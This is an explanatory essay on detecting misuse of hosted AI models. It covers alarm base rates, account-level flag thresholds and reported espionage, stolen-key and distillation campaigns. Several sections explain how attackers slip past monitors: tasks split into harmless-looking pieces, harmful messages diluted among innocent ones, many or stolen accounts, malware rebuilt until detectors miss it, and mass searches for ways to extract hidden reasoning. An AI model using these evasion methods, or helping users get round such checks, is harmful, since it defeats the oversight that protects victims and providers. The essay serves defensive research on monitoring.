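Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and a monitor flags 99% of malicious conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million conversations, 100 are malicious. The monitor flags 99 of those and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the flagged conversations are malicious.

In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer networks. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are right is

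bd / (bd + (1 − b)f),

where b is the base rate (the share of conversations that are malicious), d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. When b is tiny, f matters far more than d. In the example above, a perfect detection rate would still leave the monitor right only about 1% of the time. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in 100,000 would make it right about half the time.

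Axelsson's example was a small network with a million log entries a day, of which 20 came from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one harmless entry in 100,000. Axelsson took studies of power stations, paper mills and ships to suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. Attackers can exploit this distrust. Axelsson repeats old advice for burglars to break in during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

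False positives do less harm in a filter than in a system that bans users, because a wrongly blocked message delays a user by a few seconds. A company that banned people after a single flag would ban about a hundred innocent users for every guilty one.

### What an account's history adds

Each flag in the example is 990 times as likely on a malicious conversation as on a harmless one, so it multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by 990. If every user is either always malicious or always harmless, and one in 100,000 is malicious, the odds after one flag are about 1 to 101. A second, independent flag raises them to nearly 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

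However, harmless users who have many conversations also collect flags. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts with 200 conversations each. Attackers own 100 of the accounts, and 20 of the conversations on each are malicious. Suppose the monitor is much weaker than before and catches only half of malicious conversations, but still flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| Flags needed before review | Harmless accounts selected | Attackers selected, out of 100 | Share of selected accounts that are malicious |
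|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.8 million | 100 | 0.006% |
| 3 | about 11,300 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 4 | about 550 | 100 | 15% |
| 5 | about 22 | 99 | 82% |

With a threshold of five flags, this weaker monitor finds nearly every attacker, and about four in five of the accounts it selects are malicious. But this calculation assumes that false flags are independent, and a security teacher or a crime novelist may set off the same classifier every week. If one account in 10,000 belongs to such a person, the five-flag rule selects another 1,000 harmless accounts, and only about 9% of the selected accounts are malicious. That is too many errors for automatic bans, but people can review 1,100 accounts, whereas they couldn't read the two million harmless conversations that the monitor flags.

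The attacker's obvious reply is to use more accounts. If each malicious conversation comes from a different account, no account reaches five flags.

### Break-ins that monitors found

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful. The operators told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and they split the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude did 80–90% of the work, at times making several requests a second, and this sustained activity eventually led to the group's detection.

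Anthropic then spent ten days working out how far the campaign had spread, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so the time to detection is unknown. The intrusions were quick. In one example, Claude took between one and four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the network behind it. In another, it took two to six hours to extract and sort a database. A monitor that took a day to detect the intrusion would have been too late for that victim but perhaps in time for the next. The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams, and banning its Claude accounts would not close a back door in a victim's network.

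Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The table lists some of the cyberattacks.

| Attacker | Known duration | Harm done first |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | About three weeks on one stolen key | Broke into a French retail chain while using the key; stole over a terabyte from a technology provider in another attack |
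| A lone political hacker in Europe | A month on stolen keys | Broke into at least four websites; took about 140,000 records that included political opinions |
| A Russian espionage group | Not given | Took over 300,000 national identity records and the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts |
| A thief seeking an unreleased Claude model | Four days for attacks on about 30 AI companies | Took one AI company's keys to several providers' models, but never reached the unreleased one |

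The durations measure how long the known activity lasted, not how long Anthropic took to notice it. The company may have detected a campaign early and needed time to find all of it, or discovered it only near the end.

The stolen keys are API keys, codes that let software use a customer's account. They give the thief free computing and disguise the misuse as the activity of a legitimate customer with a long, innocent history. The political hacker switched between keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

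The Russian group also automated its response to being detected. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it. Lockheed Martin's 2011 kill-chain method was based on the assumption that attackers must reuse their tools because new ones cost too much. That assumption now looks much weaker. Monitors for AI agents face a similar problem, since more capable agents may also be better at avoiding what the monitors look for.

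### Copying a model through false accounts

A competitor can train its own model on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 false accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach.

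The individual prompts looked harmless. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The pattern appeared only when variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Shared payment methods and matching timing linked some of the accounts, and technical details of the requests pointed to particular companies.

Bans alone did little to stop the copying because the companies bought access from resellers that replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of other customers.

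The September report describes a much larger campaign. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Even at the peak rate, that many exchanges would have taken 50 days. Anthropic detected and banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, but this didn't stop the campaign because Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

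Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them all at once, instead of banning them one by one. This should make the accounts harder to replace, but it may let the copying continue longer while investigators gather evidence.

Another company's method is a nearly pure example of the asymmetry argument. It sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but some worked, and the company then used those on a larger scale. Anthropic could see all of the failed requests but didn't stop the search in time.

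Still, copying a model takes many answers, so a ban halfway through leaves the copier with only part of the material. The defender can also make each answer less useful to the copier. For example, Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable. This was a success for Fable's safeguards, but the benefit to the industry was limited because Zhipu turned to an older Claude model and a rival company's model, which it chose because it judged their safeguards weaker.

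Fortune (2026) reported the February claims as Anthropic's allegation, and that caution is reasonable. Anthropic counted the exchanges from its own records, but outsiders can't check the evidence linking them to particular companies. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports the American export controls that it says the copying undermines.

### The campaigns nobody finds

Company reports can include only the misuse that somebody detected. If a company describes 50 campaigns, there may have been 55 in total or 5,000. The detected cases probably also involve more volume and repetition than the rest, because monitors detect those most easily. Anthropic says it chose its cases for being notable and new, not typical.

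Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models and points to their stronger safeguards as the reason. That may be correct, but people misusing those models may also have hidden it better.

Campaigns discovered by outsiders could provide a rough estimate of the share a company misses. Suppose investigators working for victims find 20 campaigns that used a company's model, and the company had already caught 15 of them. Its monitors then probably catch about 75% of campaigns, as long as the investigators' methods don't favour the same conspicuous cases that the monitors do. Companies could publish how often they first learn of misuse from outsiders, which would be more informative than several more case studies.

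### Tasks split into harmless pieces

Staging attacks is a more direct way to measure what monitors miss. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested mosaic prompts, which split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions. They took the idea partly from real cases. OpenAI's misuse report of February 2025 described people who used its models at "each step of the recruitment process" to get jobs under false identities. Writing a cover letter or preparing for an interview is ordinary, so OpenAI had to look across many requests to see the fraud.

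In January 2025, a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The attack left one person dead and seven injured. A few questions like these give a monitor very little evidence of a planned attack, even when it considers them together.

Brown and colleagues tested an attack in which a small model without safeguards splits a dangerous question into parts, a stronger model with safeguards answers each part, and the small model combines the answers. They used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and small models usually get wrong. GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, mostly because it refused. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%.

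The benefit depends on what the attacker already has. With Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open-weight model, the attacker scored 73% with or without help from GPT-5. As open models improve, attackers need the hosted model less often, so less of their activity passes through the company's monitor.

Splitting a task also makes the attack harder to detect. Brown and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of each attack and tested it on single messages. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 on jailbreaks but only 0.76 on split tasks. Random guessing would give 0.5.

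In a later test, the monitor also received a user's history. A simple version reads the most recent messages, so an attacker can push a harmful message out of view by sending enough harmless ones after it. A better version keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious messages from the whole history and judges them together. With a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, this raised the AUROC on split tasks from 0.71 to 0.86.

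Diluting the harmful messages still helped the attacker. When one message in 100 was harmful and the monitor was set to catch 90% of cases, only 13% of its alarms about users were correct, compared with 1.5% of its alarms about single messages. Some of that gap is probably because harmful users were more common in the test than harmful messages. On a real service, where harmful users are much rarer, both figures would be lower.

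### A running total that rarely raised the alarm

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested another way of combining evidence, in an audit published in August. Their monitor gives each message a score ℓ, which is positive if the message looks more like part of an attack and negative if it looks more like ordinary use. It then keeps a running total,

G(new) = max(0, G(old) + ℓ),

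and raises the alarm when G reaches a threshold. The total never falls below zero, so a user can't build up credit with a long run of innocent messages. Statisticians call this rule CUSUM. For a given rate of false alarms, it is close to the fastest possible way of noticing that something has changed, provided the scores tend to rise when an attack starts.

If each message in an attack adds 0.5 to the total on average and the threshold is 3, the alarm should come after about six messages. If the messages look no worse than ordinary ones, the total stays near zero no matter how long the attack lasts.

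Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 four-turn conversations with six open-weight models, spreading an attack over several messages in each. The attack succeeded in 2,526 conversations, and the monitor flagged only 306 of those (12.1%). It flagged 15.1% of the conversations in which no jailbreak succeeded, so it was slightly less likely to flag a conversation when the attack worked.

Those figures are very poor, but they may not describe account-level monitoring well. A running total has little time to grow over four messages, while an account may contain hundreds. The general approach's designers had reported 93% success on their own test, but they hadn't specified a running total. Pratap and colleagues added one, and they also treat every conversation without a successful jailbreak as clean, so some of the supposed false alarms may have been correct warnings about failed attacks, which a company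 would want.

The audit shows that a longer history helps a monitor only if the individual messages contain some evidence. When they contain none, a monitor has to look at other signs, such as payment details, timing or what the user does with the answers.

### Repairing a jailbreak after one example

Once a monitor finds a working jailbreak, the company can try to block all similar ones. Peng and colleagues tested how many examples this takes, using six kinds of jailbreak and three models from 2023 and 2024. They gave the defender one successful example of each kind. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each example, and the defender used these to retrain a filter that screens incoming messages.

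Training on the examples and their variations cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kind. The factor was more than 15 for altered attacks that the defender hadn't seen, such as one that used Morse code where the example had used a simpler cipher. Refusals of harmless messages hardly rose. Much of the reduction came from the variations, because training on the original examples alone left an average success rate of 12%, compared with about 1.3% with all the variations.

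A 15-fold reduction in the attacker's success rate matters most when each attempt risks a ban. If that risk (q) is 5% and the repair cuts the success rate (p) from 30% to 2%, the attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban, p/(p + q), falls from 86% to 29%.

The experiment used old attacks, and nobody adapted them to the repaired filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might find ways around it. The experiment also assumes that the company recognises a successful jailbreak soon after it happens, and the tests with split tasks cast doubt on that assumption. Rapid repair is suited to stopping projects that need long use of a jailbroken model, since the company may repair the filter before the user finishes. Peng and colleagues warn that it may not be enough when a single answer can do serious harm.

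### Identity checks and privacy

Account-level monitoring works only if the company can tell which accounts belong together. Brown and colleagues suggest stronger identity or payment checks to make new accounts harder to get. After the copying campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which were the most common routes to false accounts.

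Such checks deter individuals better than large organisations. If a check added $20 to the price of each account, 24,000 accounts would cost an extra $480,000. A student or a petty criminal would give up long before spending that much, but a company training a leading AI model might consider it a low price.

Criminals can also beat identity checks. Anthropic describes a group whose bots passed automated checks on financial and shopping sites. The group also led victims to a fake page that relayed a genuine identity check, then took over the verified session once the victim completed the check. Stricter checks may therefore increase demand for stolen accounts, but they would still slow the replacement of banned accounts, which was the main weakness in the copying cases.

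Linking a person's conversations over months also gives a company a detailed record of that person's life. The September report shows how much investigators can see. Moonshot had silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, so Anthropic could read requests from people who had never chosen to use its service. One of these people, probably connected to the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single targeted person. Others had exposed passwords and their employers' internal code.

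A company could limit the intrusion on users' privacy by deleting old conversations, but an attacker could then wait until the record is deleted. The company would also store less if it kept only the 30 most suspicious messages, as Brown and colleagues' monitor does. But those messages could easily be the most private ones, such as questions about drugs or violence at home.

### Users no monitor can see

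None of this applies to someone who runs an open-weight model at home. Pratap and colleagues note that such models lack the moderation and abuse detection of a hosted service.

Copying can move a skill from a monitored model to an unmonitored one. Anthropic reports that a model trained on Claude's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over. If the copier then publishes the weights, the original company may have no way to see how people use the new model, even if it caught and banned every account involved.
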